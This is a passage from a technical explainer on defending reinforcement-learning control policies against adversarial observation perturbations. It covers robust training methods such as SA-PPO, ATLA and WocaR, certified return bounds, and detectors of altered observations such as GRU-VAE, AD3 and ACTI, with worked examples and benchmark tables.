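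An optimal policy would have to do at least as well as every other policy from every starting state. To match the 100 points available from S2 and S3, it must stay whenever it sees S2 or S3, and also whenever it sees S1, since the attacker can show S1 to an agent that is in S2. But a policy that always stays earns nothing from S1, where a policy that chooses by coin toss earns 50. The proof covers only policies that react to the current observation alone, so a policy with a memory may do better. A designer who knows where episodes begin can still look for the policy with the best worst-case value from there.

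The 2020 paper's bound on lost value, mentioned earlier, reads in full:

max over s of [V(s) − V_worst(s)] ≤ α × max over s, and over ŝ in B(s), of D_TV(π(· | s), π(· | ŝ))

α = 2 × [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × (largest absolute reward)

D_TV is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of actions. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The coin toss has a distance of 0, so it loses no reward.

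The bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99 and a largest reward of 1, α is 19,802. The first policy in the table has a distance of 1 and loses 100 points, while the bound allows a loss of up to 19,802. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 100, so the bound adds information only when the distance is below about 0.005. The bound is a reason to make policies smooth, but it rarely provides a usable guarantee.

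### The smoothness penalty

Zhang and colleagues turned the bound into a training penalty, or *regulariser*, in three steps:

1. Total variation distance is hard to compute for most distributions, so they used the inequality D_TV ≤ √(D_KL/2), where D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.
2. For a PPO policy whose spread Σ is the same in every state, D_KL is half the quantity that the opposite attack maximises.
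3. Nobody can check every possible state, so they replaced the maximum over states with a sum over the states that the policy visits in training.

penalty = ½ Σ over visited s of max over ŝ in B(s) of (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))

Here μ(s) is the centre of the policy's action distribution in state s. The method, SA-PPO, minimises PPO's usual loss plus κ times this penalty, where κ sets how much smoothness counts relative to reward. Each update computes the opposite attack against the current network, then adjusts its weights so that the attack moves the action less.

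The researchers estimated the inner maximum with either a gradient search, as an attacker would, or a *convex relaxation*, which carries upper and lower limits on the input through the network layer by layer to get an upper bound on how far the output can move. Lowering this bound is safer than relying on the search because the true maximum cannot exceed the bound, but the bound may be far above it.

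SA-PPO collects data while the policy acts on true observations and, like offline augmentation, computes perturbations afterwards on the stored states, so training does not require an attack on a running robot. The policy still has to learn its task in the environment, including the falls that happen in ordinary training, and protecting an existing policy this way means training it further or replacing it. The method mainly adds computing time. For agents that play Atari games, training on one graphics card took 40 to 50 hours instead of 15, with the same number of training frames.

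The penalty worked best on Humanoid, with a perturbation budget of 0.075. The strongest of five attacks cut an ordinary PPO policy's return from 5,271 to 884. The best SA-PPO policy's return was 6,624 without an attack and 6,074 under attack. The gain was much smaller on Hopper, where SA-PPO raised the return under the strongest attack from 733 to 1,403.

Simply attacking the policy during training did not work in these experiments. The Hopper policy's clean return fell to 174 when a gradient attack altered half of the training observations, and to 6 when it altered all of them. A year later, Zhang and colleagues tested a similar method, and their policy did learn to hop, with a clean return of 2,755. But the strongest attack cut its return to 291, less than half of an ordinary PPO policy's return under attack.

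### ATLA: taking turns with a learned adversary

Smoothness cannot repair a policy whose decisions are fragile in themselves. The lookup-table policy in the grid world described earlier has no network to smooth, so it needs to make different decisions. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues therefore trained policies against the adversary from the optimal attack. They called the method *alternating training with learned adversaries*, or ATLA:

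1. Start with an untrained policy and an untrained adversary.
2. Freeze the adversary. Run the policy in the environment while the adversary alters every observation, and update the policy with PPO to raise the return.
3. Freeze the policy. Run the two together again, and update the adversary with PPO to lower the return.
4. Return to step 2.

The policy and the attacker take turns, each making one update at a time. The policy and its value function see only altered observations. The simulator could supply the true state during training, but doing so made the results worse.

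Memory helps the policy withstand the attack. Unlike the adversary, which sees the true state, the policy faces a *partially observable* decision process, because two different states can produce the same altered observation. Past observations and actions help it work out which state is the real one. In the grid world, a specialised solver found a policy with eight memory states that almost eliminated the effect of the attack. Such solvers can't handle problems as large as the MuJoCo robots, so the robot policies used an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries information from one step to the next.

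ATLA trained for 5 million environment steps on each of Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, compared with 2 million for ordinary PPO. Both trained for 10 million steps on Ant. In Hopper, 5 million steps are about 11 hours of simulated time. The paper does not state whether its totals include the steps that trained the adversary. If they do not, the totals for ATLA are about twice as high, because the policy and the adversary collect equal batches. Training outcomes vary widely, so the researchers trained 21 policies for each setting and reported the one with median robustness.

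The table gives the return without an attack, followed by the lowest return under six kinds of attack, including 100 to 200 separately trained adversaries for each policy.

| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 5,687 / −872 | 7,117 / −660 |
| PPO with LSTM | 3,060 / 784 | 2,785 / 1,259 | 5,696 / −513 | 5,609 / −886 |
| SA-PPO | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 3,632 / 3,028 |
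| ATLA | 2,559 / 976 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 4,894 / 33 | 5,417 / 2,170 |
| ATLA with LSTM | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,612 / 716 | 5,766 / 2,485 |
| ATLA with LSTM and smoothness penalty | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 5,359 / 3,765 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

Memory alone gave little protection, but it improved ATLA on all four robots. On Ant, where the adversary is hard to train because its output is large, ATLA without the smoothness penalty was still weak. Adding the penalty raised the return under attack from 716 to 3,765.

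The combined method was the most robust on every task, but an attack could still cut the Hopper policy's return by almost half. Robustness also did not rise steadily during training. Under the Robust SARSA attack, the combined Hopper policy earned 3,181 after 80% of its training and 2,244 at the end. Someone who trains a single policy and keeps the last version may therefore get a much weaker defence than an earlier version would have given.

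### What robust training costs when nobody attacks

SA-PPO lost 49% of the clean return on HalfCheetah and 25% on Ant, lost nothing on Walker2d, and gained 17% on Hopper. The combined method lost 14% on Walker2d, 13% on HalfCheetah and 6% on Ant, and gained 4% on Hopper. The losses on HalfCheetah are real, but the smallest of these differences mean little because returns often vary by several hundred points between episodes.

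One cause is the smoothness itself. In the earlier worked example, an attacker could change the action of the policy a = 4x − 3y by at most 0.7. Halving both weights, to a = 2x − 1.5y, cuts that to 0.35. But when x = 0.4 and y = 0.2, the action also falls from 1 to 0.5, so if the task needed an action of 1, the policy performs worse on true observations. This loss in performance grows with κ. At the largest penalty Zhang and colleagues tried on Hopper, the clean return was only 1,436.

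Caution also lowers a policy's reward when there is no attack. In the three-state example, choosing actions by coin toss protects the agent completely but halves its reward without an attack. A policy trained only under attack may also learn to act as if its observations are always perturbed. The ATLA policy without memory scored 2,559 on Hopper with true observations and 3,497 under one of the weaker gradient attacks, although both scores varied widely between episodes.

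When a task allows smooth behaviour, the penalty can leave performance on unperturbed observations unchanged or even improve it. The best example is Humanoid, where the improvement was large. Because Humanoid is hard to train, Zhang and colleagues repeated the training at least 15 times to confirm that the improvement was not luck.

### Cheaper and less pessimistic training

The later variants each address a particular weakness of ATLA. Sun and colleagues' PA-ATLA replaces ATLA's adversary with PA-AD, which has less to learn. PA-AD needs access to the victim's network, which the defender has when training the policy. PA-ATLA improved robustness on many tasks but still requires training an attacker alongside the policy.

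Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, removed the trained attacker altogether. They point out that ATLA and PA-ATLA double the samples and computation needed, and that learning the attack can be harder than learning the task. Their method, WocaR, instead learns a second Q-function that estimates the worst case. Where the ordinary Bellman equation uses the policy's own next action, WocaR substitutes the least valuable action that an attacker could induce:

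target = r + γ × min over a′ in A_adv(s′) of Q_worst(s′, a′)

A_adv(s′) contains every action that the policy would take for some observation in the box around s′. In the worked example, the set runs from 0.3 to 1.7, so the target would use the value of action 0.3 (−1.44) instead of the clean action's value (−0.25). WocaR finds the limits of this set by convex relaxation, which may make the set slightly too large and the estimate too pessimistic. With the exact set, repeated updates provably converge on the policy's true worst-case value.

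The policy then learns to prefer actions with both a high ordinary value and a high worst-case value. Suppose two routes lead home and one passes beside a bomb. A smoothness penalty is the same for both routes if the policy reacts equally smoothly on each, but the worst-case value is much lower on the route beside the bomb. WocaR also strengthens the smoothness penalty in states where decisions matter most.

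On Walker2d, WocaR's worst-case return was 20% higher than PA-ATLA's, with about half the samples and running time. The PA-ATLA walker had learned to move by jumping on one leg, which Liang and colleagues thought might be a sign of overfitting to one attacker. The WocaR walker lowered its body instead. WocaR estimates the effects of attacks without carrying them out, so its estimates depend on how well ordinary training data cover the states that an attack would lead to. The data may cover some of these states because the walker falls often early in training. Offline augmentation also depends on this coverage.

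ATLA's adversary can raise a sensor reading by ε at one step and lower it by ε at the next. Many real errors persist, however, as when a drifting sensor reads too high for minutes at a time. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, argue that earlier methods typically treated the noise at each step as independent. Their method, GRAD, models training as a zero-sum game between an agent and an adversary, neither of which has full information. It searches for an approximate equilibrium, in which neither side can gain much by changing only its own strategy. On continuous-control tasks, GRAD was more robust than earlier methods against both independent perturbations and those linked across time steps.

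*Beyond Worst-case Attacks* (2024) addresses the reward that a policy loses by always guarding against the worst case. An attacker may first have to get past well-protected sensors, which limits how often and how strongly it can strike, so most of the time this loss is needless. The paper's method, PROTECTED, trains a small set of policies and adapts among them while the system runs. It keeps only *non-dominated* policies, meaning those that no other policy matches or beats against every attacker. In the three-state example, such a set could include both the policy that earns 100 without an attack and the coin toss that earns 50 under any attack. The benefit depends on recognizing the current situation quickly enough, which a detector must also do.

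PPO wastes data by discarding its latest runs after learning from them, while *off-policy* algorithms such as TD3 store past steps and reuse them. According to *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025), ATLA and PA-ATLA had been confined to algorithms like PPO, and needed twice as many training steps, because they optimise the policy and the attacker in turn. The paper develops an off-policy method that makes this alternation virtual.

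### Robust training in 2026

Recent work extends robust training to other attackers and other kinds of system. Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma (2026), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation*, study behaviour-targeted attacks, in which the attacker wants the victim to behave in a chosen way rather than just fail. Their attack learns from demonstrations of the desired behaviour and needs only limited access to the victim's policy. They prove that a policy's sensitivity to changes in its observations matters most early in an episode, so their defence, time-discounted regularisation, penalises sensitivity more heavily at the start. It made the policies more robust while preserving performance on the original task. The emphasis on early steps agrees with the timing tests on world-model agents described earlier.

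Ahmed (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, trained teams of four robots to reach their goals on a small shared grid. All four use the same policy, so one perturbation that works on it can block the whole team. Without a defence, an average of 95.8% of the robots reached their goals, but only 2.5% did under the strongest attack.

Ahmed's first recipe, Adv-PPO, trains on a mixture of true and altered observations and adds the SA-PPO penalty and a similar penalty for random noise. Because performance can fluctuate during training, as it did with ATLA, Adv-PPO keeps the version of the policy that does best under attack on separate test maps. The training attacks target a frozen copy of the unprotected policy. When Ahmed had them target the current policy instead, that policy soon stopped exploring and settled on nearly fixed choices. The second recipe adds a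 term that rewards the policy for keeping its preferred action when random noise changes the input.

| Policy | Success without an attack | Success under the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 95.8% | 2.5% |
| Adv-PPO | 96.7% | 59.2% |
| Adv-PPO with the noise term | 95.0% | 77.5% |

These gains came with almost no loss in clean performance, but the test was easier than ATLA's because its 21 attack settings used gradient attacks and random sensor faults, with no adversary trained against the finished policy. The noise term added only 2.4 percentage points on average across all 21 settings.

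The observations in this task are also all zeros and ones, and the strongest attack could change each number by at most 0.2. Rounding each number to the nearest whole number would therefore have exactly undone the gradient attacks at that budget. Ahmed did not test this because he deliberately excluded any processing in front of the policy, but here a trivial denoiser would beat robust training. Rounding would not work for robot joint angles and velocities, which can take any value.

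In *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models*, Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues (2026) divide an agent's world model into an encoder, which compresses an image into an internal description, and a predictor, which estimates how that description will change. They conclude that the encoder should be made robust, because training the predictor alone is not enough. If the encoder gives the same description to altered images of two situations that develop differently, the predictor will make the same forecast for both and be wrong about at least one. Adversarially trained encoders significantly improved robustness in all four families of world model the researchers tested, including r2Dreamer and Cosmos 3.

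Their theory assumes that every altered image could have come from only one true state, which holds if the budget is at most half the distance between the closest two clean images. The SA-MDP does not assume this. In the three-state example, any state can look like any other, so no encoder or denoiser could recover the true state from a single observation.

### Guaranteed lower bounds on return

All the attacked returns above were measured against particular attacks, and a stronger attack could lower them. *Certification* methods instead calculate a lower bound on the policy's return under any attack within the budget.

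In games with a few possible moves, certifying every action in a run can be enough to guarantee its score. Zhang and colleagues did this for their SA-DQN agent in test runs of Pong, with a perturbation budget of 1/255 of the brightness range. In RoadRunner they could certify only 47.5% of actions. Each uncertified step allows several possible next moves, so the number of possible games soon becomes too large to check. A robot's torques can always shift a little, so for robots they could certify only a limit on the shift. Turning this into a limit on lost return would require knowing how the robot's physics magnifies small errors.

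Newer methods certify the return directly by using a *smoothed policy*, which adds random noise to each observation before acting. The noise already spreads the policy's inputs over a range, so a small perturbation changes the probabilities of whole episodes only slightly, which limits how far the expected return can fall.

Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extended the approach to users who dislike unpredictable results. They certify the quantity

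(1/β) log E[exp(β × return)], with β below 0

which for small β is roughly the average return minus |β|/2 times its variance. Policies trained to avoid risk generally had higher certified bounds than policies trained for the average alone, especially with large attack budgets. Beyond a certain point, more risk aversion lowered the bounds, because the policies became too conservative to earn much.

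These certificates apply to the smoothed policy, not the original one. Their budget also limits the total perturbation over an episode, whereas the MuJoCo experiments limit each step separately. An attacker who changes all 11 numbers in the Hopper observation by the full 0.075 for 1,000 steps produces a total perturbation of about 7.9 in Euclidean norm. A certificate for a total of 1 would cover only 16 steps of this attack.

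## Detecting an altered observation

Xiong and colleagues' defence leaves the policy unchanged and replaces an observation with the denoiser's estimate only when the detector flags it. Without the detector, the policy would act on the denoiser's estimate at every step, even when the original observation was correct. Every estimate contains some error, so a good detector preserves the policy's performance on unaltered observations. Robust training often reduces that performance.

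### Autoencoders

An *autoencoder* is a neural network that learns to reproduce its input from a compressed version of it. The encoder compresses the input into a short list of numbers, the *latent code*, and the decoder rebuilds the input from that code. The code is too short to describe every possible input, so the network has to rely on regularities in its training data. If those data are all clean, a large *reconstruction error*, the difference between input and output, suggests that a new input doesn't fit those regularities.

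The earlier policy a = 4x − 3y gives a small example. Suppose y is always half of x without an attack. One number can then describe any clean observation, and a suitable autoencoder encodes (x, y) as c = (2x + y)/5 and decodes c to (2c, c). The true observation is (0.4, 0.2), the attack budget is 0.1, and the detector raises an alarm when either coordinate differs from its reconstruction by more than 0.04.

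| Observation received | Reconstruction | Largest error | Alarm | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.2), unaltered | (0.4, 0.2) | 0 | No | 1.00 |
| (0.5, 0.1) | (0.44, 0.22) | 0.12 | Yes | 1.70 |
| (0.5, 0.25) | (0.5, 0.25) | 0 | No | 1.25 |
| (0.475, 0.3) | (0.5, 0.25) | 0.05 | Yes | 1.00 |

The detector catches the most harmful change, in the second row. It misses the change in the third row, which keeps y at half of x, but an attacker who keeps to this pattern can shift the action by only 0.25 instead of 0.7. It also flags the change in the last row, which does not affect the action.

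Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) warn in *OOD-RL-Bench*, a benchmark of detectors for reinforcement learning, that a flexible autoencoder can sometimes reconstruct abnormal inputs with little error. They also caution against treating the reconstruction error as a probability that something is wrong.

### Variational autoencoders

A *variational autoencoder* (VAE) adds randomness to the code. For each number in the code, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the network draws the number from the normal distribution they define. The decoder is trained to reconstruct the observation from this noisy code, so it learns to turn similar codes into similar observations.

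Training also penalises the encoder when its distribution differs from a reference distribution, the *prior*. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. If the prior has centre m and a variance of 1 for each number in the code, the penalty is

D_KL = ½ × sum over the code of [(μ − m)² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²]

The penalty is zero when μ = m and σ = 1. If m is fixed, such a code contains no information about the input. Moving μ away from m or reducing σ below 1 lets the code carry more information but raises the penalty. The encoder therefore encodes more precisely the features that help it reconstruct many training examples, which makes it harder for the network to copy an unusual input.

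### Gated recurrent units

The third row of the table shows an observation that looks normal by itself. But if x had been 0.39 one step earlier and usually changed by about 0.01 per step, a reading of 0.5 would be suspicious. A detector needs a memory of earlier observations to notice the jump.

A *recurrent network* keeps a list of numbers, the hidden state h, and updates it with each new observation. The *gated recurrent unit*, or GRU, is a simpler relative of the LSTM. It controls the update with two *gates*, which are lists of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the new observation and the old hidden state:

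1. The reset gate r determines how much of the old state to use when proposing a new one.
2. The network computes a candidate state, h̃ = tanh(W o + U (r ⊙ h_old) + b), where ⊙ multiplies the lists entry by entry and training sets W, U and b.
3. The update gate u blends the old state with the candidate: h_new = (1 − u) ⊙ h_old + u ⊙ h̃.

If one entry of the hidden state is 0.8, its candidate value is 0.2 and its update gate is 0.1, the new value is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. A small update gate preserves information for many steps, and a gate near 1 replaces it in one step.

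### The detector's objective

The detector of Xiong and colleagues combines these parts into a GRU-VAE. At each step, a GRU takes in the new observation, and two linear layers map its hidden state to the mean and log variance of the code z. The network samples z, then decodes it deterministically with a second GRU, which has its own hidden state, and another linear layer.

The network trains only on clean sequences, by maximising

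L_det = E[log p(o | z, h_dec)] − D_KL(q(z | o, h_enc) ‖ pr(z))

- In the first term, p(o | z, h_dec) is the likelihood that the decoder assigns to the observation that went in, given the code and the decoder's memory. E averages over the random draws of z. Under the common assumption of normally distributed errors of fixed size, maximising this term means minimising the squared reconstruction error.
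- The second term is the VAE penalty. Here q is the encoder's distribution, which depends on the observation and the encoder's memory, and pr is the prior.

A standard VAE centres its prior on zero. Xiong and colleagues fix the prior's variance at 1 but let the network learn its centre, which can change with the observations. They took this idea from a detector that Park, Hoshi and Kemp had built for robot-assisted feeding. It suits a repetitive movement such as hopping, because the code for a landing need not resemble the code for the top of a jump. Suppose one number in the code has μ = 2 and σ = 0.1. With the prior centred on 0 the penalty is 3.81, but with the centre at 2 it is 1.81. The drawback of a flexible centre is that if it followed μ exactly, the penalty would limit only the spread, and the network could more easily learn to copy its input.

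### From reconstruction to alarm

The detector raises an alarm when

‖o − o′‖∞ > C

where o is the observation received, o′ is its reconstruction and C is the threshold. This is the norm that defines the attack budget, so one badly reconstructed coordinate is enough. In Humanoid, however, any of 376 coordinates can cause a false alarm. If each one exceeded the threshold by chance once in 10,000 clean steps, independently of the others, Humanoid would have a false alarm at 3.7% of steps and Hopper, with 11 coordinates, at 0.1%.

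This example uses Hopper with an attack budget of 0.075 and an illustrative threshold of 0.04. At a clean step, the torso tilts by 0.02 radians and the detector reconstructs 0.03, an error of 0.01. None of the other ten errors exceeds 0.02, so the detector raises no alarm. The policy receives the original observation, not the reconstruction.

At the attacked step, the true tilt is again 0.02, but the attacker lowers the reading by the full 0.075, to −0.055. This jump does not fit the recent movement, and the detector reconstructs the tilt as −0.005. The reconstruction differs from the reading by 0.05, an error large enough to raise an alarm, so the denoiser's estimate replaces the observation. The reconstruction was also 0.025 away from the true tilt, but the alarm depends only on its distance from the reading.

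If the reconstruction were perfect, the error at an attacked step would equal the attacker's change, which is at most ε. A useful threshold therefore normally has to be below ε, and the detector has to reconstruct every coordinate of a clean observation with an error smaller than that threshold. This takes a lot of data. Xiong and colleagues recorded 20,000 clean trajectories each for Ant and Humanoid, and 10,000 for each of the other three robots.

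### How often the detector is right

Xiong and colleagues measured the detector's accuracy (the share of clean steps that cause no alarm) without an attack. Under each of the four attacks, they measured the *missed-attack rate* (the share of altered observations that cause no alarm) and the F1 score. F1 is the harmonic mean of *precision* (the share of alarms that are correct) and *recall* (the share of altered observations caught), and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The table gives the worst result across the four attacks, and the share of the policy's clean return that remains when the defence runs without an attack.

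| Policy | Clean accuracy | Lowest F1 | Highest missed-attack rate | Clean return kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, TD3 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.07 | 97% |
| Hopper, PPO | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 100% |
| Walker2d, TD3 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 100% |
| Walker2d, PPO | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.05 | 99% |
| HalfCheetah, TD3 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 91% |
| HalfCheetah, PPO | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 95% |
| Ant, TD3 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 100% |
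| Ant, PPO | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 97% |
| Humanoid, TD3 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.08 | 98% |
| Humanoid, PPO | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 97% |

These figures come from the paper's results table, which the paper's text contradicts in places. Xiong and colleagues attribute the two lowest F1 scores, 0.82 and 0.88, to the Hopper PPO policy in the text, but the table lists them under Hopper TD3. They also give a missed-attack rate of 0.01 where the table has 0.07, and describe the remaining rates as below 0.04, although the table includes 0.05, 0.07 and 0.08.

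The Humanoid TD3 policy under the opposite attack has the highest missed-attack rate, 0.08. About one in twelve altered observations went undetected and reached that policy without being denoised. The rate rounds to zero in 25 of the 40 combinations of policy and attack.

An accuracy of 0.95 means about 50 needless interventions in a 1,000-step episode, and their effect varies widely between tasks. At this accuracy, the Walker2d PPO policy kept 99% of its clean return, while the HalfCheetah TD3 policy kept only 91%, falling from 9,790 to 8,935. If false alarms caused the whole loss, each one reduced the return by about half a point for the Walker2d policy and about 17 points for the HalfCheetah policy. The HalfCheetah policy normally earns less than 10 points per step, so a bad replacement observation must have slowed the cheetah for more than one step. The HalfCheetah PPO policy lost 5%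 with only about 10 false alarms per episode. Accuracy alone therefore does not predict the loss from false alarms, which also depends on how good the replacements are and how well the policy recovers from a bad one.

The lowest F1 score, 0.82, occurred under the opposite attack on Hopper TD3. The detector missed almost no attacks there, so its precision must have been about 0.69, meaning that roughly three in ten alarms were false. An earlier attack may have pushed the robot into an unusual position where true observations looked strange, or altered observations may have remained in the detector's memory. Precision could also be low because attacks were rare. With false alarms at 1% of clean steps, it would fall to this level if the attacker altered about 2% of observations. The results can't separate these explanations because the attack frequency is unknown.

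Precision would be even lower in ordinary use if attacks were rarer. If an attacker altered 10 of the 1,000 observations in an episode and the detector caught them all, a 5% false-alarm rate would still produce about 50 false alarms, so about five in six alarms would be false.

### Which attacks set the threshold

The detector's network trains only on clean data, but setting its threshold, C, also requires altered observations. Xiong and colleagues report in their appendix that they chose C first to bring the missed-attack rate close to zero, then to make F1 as high as possible, and neither can be measured without examples of altered observations. They don't identify the attacks that produced these examples or say whether the examples were separate from those in the reported results.

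Copies of recorded observations altered with the opposite and Q-function attacks would have been enough to tune the threshold, and using them would have kept the whole procedure offline. If the examples instead came from runs under all four attacks, the defence would have needed some of the risky sampling it is meant to avoid, and the detection rates for the optimal and enchanting attacks would partly reflect tuning on those attacks. The results table shows low missed-attack rates for all four attacks, which could be because the threshold was tuned on all of them or because the detector generalised well.

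A defender can also set the threshold using clean data alone, for example at the 95th percentile of scores on clean runs, which gives false alarms at about 5% of steps. This requires no assumptions about the attacker, but it doesn't control the rate of missed attacks.

### Comparing actions instead of observations

A reconstruction detector treats all unusual observations alike, whether or not they affect the policy. Visual foresight instead checks whether an observation leads to an unexpected action. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, developed it for Atari games. The lead author had also worked on the enchanting attack. Each step runs as follows:

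1. A separate network predicts the current video frame from previous frames and the actions taken.
2. The policy processes both the predicted frame and the frame received, which gives two distributions over actions.
3. If the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities exceeds a threshold, the detector raises an alarm.
4. After an alarm, the agent acts on the predicted frame.

In the two-number example, this method would not flag the harmless change to (0.475, 0.3). If it predicted the observation correctly, it could also detect the change to (0.5, 0.25), which the simple autoencoder missed. The predictor can be trained on recorded play alone, here a million frames per game, without any attacked examples.

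Lin and colleagues tested their frame-prediction detector in five games against three gradient attacks, with half of the frames under attack. It compared favourably with three detectors that process each frame separately. One of these was an autoencoder with nearly the same architecture and the same amount of training data, which suggests that the advantage came from using past frames and actions. Detection in Pong improved as the frame predictor became more accurate. The method therefore suits games and controlled indoor robotics better than open environments, where the next image is hard to predict.

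Earlier frames may be altered too. Lin and colleagues argued that this matters little because the perturbations target the policy, not the predictor, and the detector still worked during 200 consecutive attacked frames. But Tekgul and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, found that the detector handled *universal perturbations* badly. These are patterns calculated in advance and added to every observation. Their Pong agent scored 21 without an attack. With visual foresight, it still scored 21 under an ordinary gradient attack, but 0.7, 0.4 and −21 under three universal attacks.

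These attacks were not designed to evade visual foresight. Tekgul and colleagues identify the frame predictor's accuracy and the choice of threshold as the method's weaknesses. A constant pattern may also pass from the past frames into the predicted frame. The two actions would then agree even though both were wrong.

Tekgul and colleagues proposed the Action Distribution Divergence Detector (AD3), which uses the order of an agent's actions and not its observations. AD3 first uses a set of clean episodes to estimate the probability of each action given the previous one. It then sets a threshold based on how much these probabilities vary in a second set of clean episodes. During play, it re-estimates the probabilities for the current episode and raises an alarm if their Kullback–Leibler divergence from the clean values stays above the threshold for a period of time.

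Suppose an agent normally repeats "up" 90% of the time and does something else 10% of the time. If an attack makes both equally likely, the divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51. It would be zero if the agent's behaviour were unchanged.

In Pong, AD3 detected all five attacks without a false alarm. In Freeway, its detection was perfect in 12 of 15 combinations of attack and agent. It performed worse in Breakout, where an attacked game often ended before AD3 had enough actions to detect the attack. AD3 is also designed for attacks that continue throughout the episode. Tekgul and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could avoid detection by attacking less often, though this would weaken the attack.

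AD3 detects that an episode is under attack but not which observations were altered, so a denoiser could not use it to choose which steps to repair. Its proposed response is to suspend the game before the agent loses, which is not possible for a hopper in mid-air. AD3 also counts discrete moves, so using it with continuous torques would require dividing them into ranges first.

### Density and transitions

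*Density estimation* scores an observation by how common similar observations are in clean data. The simplest version, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far an observation lies from the clean average, allowing for how the coordinates normally vary together. *Kernel density estimation* makes no assumption about the overall shape of the data. It places a small bump of probability on each of n recorded observations and adds them up:

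p(x) = 1/(n hᵈ) × sum over i of K((x − xᵢ)/h)

K is the shape of the bump, h is its width, and d is the number of coordinates. The detector's score is −log p(x), which is high where clean observations are rare. The method works poorly with many coordinates because even a large recording leaves most of the space empty. When applied to one observation at a time, it also cannot detect an observation that looks normal but arrives at the wrong moment.

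A *transition model* addresses this problem by predicting the next observation from the current one and the action. A hopper that applies a given torque at a given tilt can reach only a narrow range of next tilts, and the detector scores how far the new observation falls outside that range. One such detector, PEDM, trains several networks that each predict a distribution of next observations. It draws samples from all of them and uses the error of the closest sample as its score, so a movement that is merely hard to predict is less likely to cause an alarm.

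### Detectors in 2026

*OOD-RL-Bench* tests eight detectors on LunarLander, a simulated landing task, with nine artificial faults that begin a third of the way through the episode. Its main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen score from a faulty run is higher than one from a clean run. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

Mittag and colleagues compare faulty and clean runs at the same time steps, because detector scores can drift during an episode even when nothing is wrong. One detector, which measures how quickly similar trajectories diverge, had an AUROC of 0.90 when they compared scores before and after the fault began. At matched times its AUROC was only 0.54, because most of its apparent success had come from telling late steps from early ones.

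PEDM had the highest average score, 0.874, followed by summary statistics over a moving window at 0.839, kernel density estimation at 0.730 and an autoencoder at 0.705. Some detectors separated random sensor noise and missing readings from clean data almost perfectly. Delayed observations were much harder to detect because each one is a real observation from a few steps earlier, and the best detector, PEDM, scored only 0.697 on them.

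A detector can have a good AUROC and still raise its alarm late. PEDM's threshold was the highest score it had produced on held-out clean data. With this strict threshold, it took an average of 272 steps to raise an alarm, out of the 334 left in the episode. Timely detection therefore depends heavily on the threshold, and Xiong and colleagues tuned theirs with attacked examples.

In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the same researchers, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, extended the tests to six tasks, including HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid with TD3 policies. They compared 15 detectors, including a new one, ACTI. They trained each detector on just 30 clean episodes per policy and, for nearly all of them, set the threshold at the 95th percentile of clean scores. The table gives AUROC and the average number of steps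 before an alarm for the four faults they could test in every task.

| Detector | HalfCheetah | Ant | Humanoid | Average, six tasks | Steps to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 0.769 | 0.652 | 0.666 | 0.715 | 47 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.890 | 0.916 | 0.959 | 0.827 | 53 |
| Autoencoder | 0.923 | 0.926 | 0.939 | 0.861 | 31 |
| PEDM | 0.969 | 0.961 | 0.981 | 0.917 | 13 |
| ACTI | 0.986 | 0.982 | 0.988 | 0.958 | 11 |

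Detectors that model transitions did best on all three robots. The autoencoder in this comparison reconstructs each observation without memory of earlier ones, so a GRU-VAE would probably do better.

ACTI trains one network to predict the next state from the current state and action, and another to work backwards from the next state to the current one. Its raw score is the difference between the two log-likelihoods:

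i = log q_forward(s′ | s, a) − log q_backward(s | s′, a)

The idea was that a movement that is simply hard to predict would be hard to predict in both directions, so the difficulty would cancel out. ACTI then measures how far i is from its normal value at that point in the episode and averages that distance over the last 20 steps.

The backward model was unnecessary. A version with only the forward model had a statistically indistinguishable AUROC and raised alarms about two steps sooner, and Mittag and colleagues recommend it. Averaging improved detection much more. For faults of medium strength, it raised AUROC from 0.929 for single steps to 0.969 for 20-step averages, but delayed the alarm from 2.2 steps to 6.2. Including the action raised AUROC by only 0.010, probably because these policies almost always choose the same action in the same state.

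Averaging works well for faults that persist, but a detector that controls a denoiser has to classify each observation immediately. Attacks on isolated observations would also change a 20-step average less than persistent faults do. ACTI uses normal values for each point in an episode, which makes it difficult to apply to robots that run continuously and have no fixed starting point.

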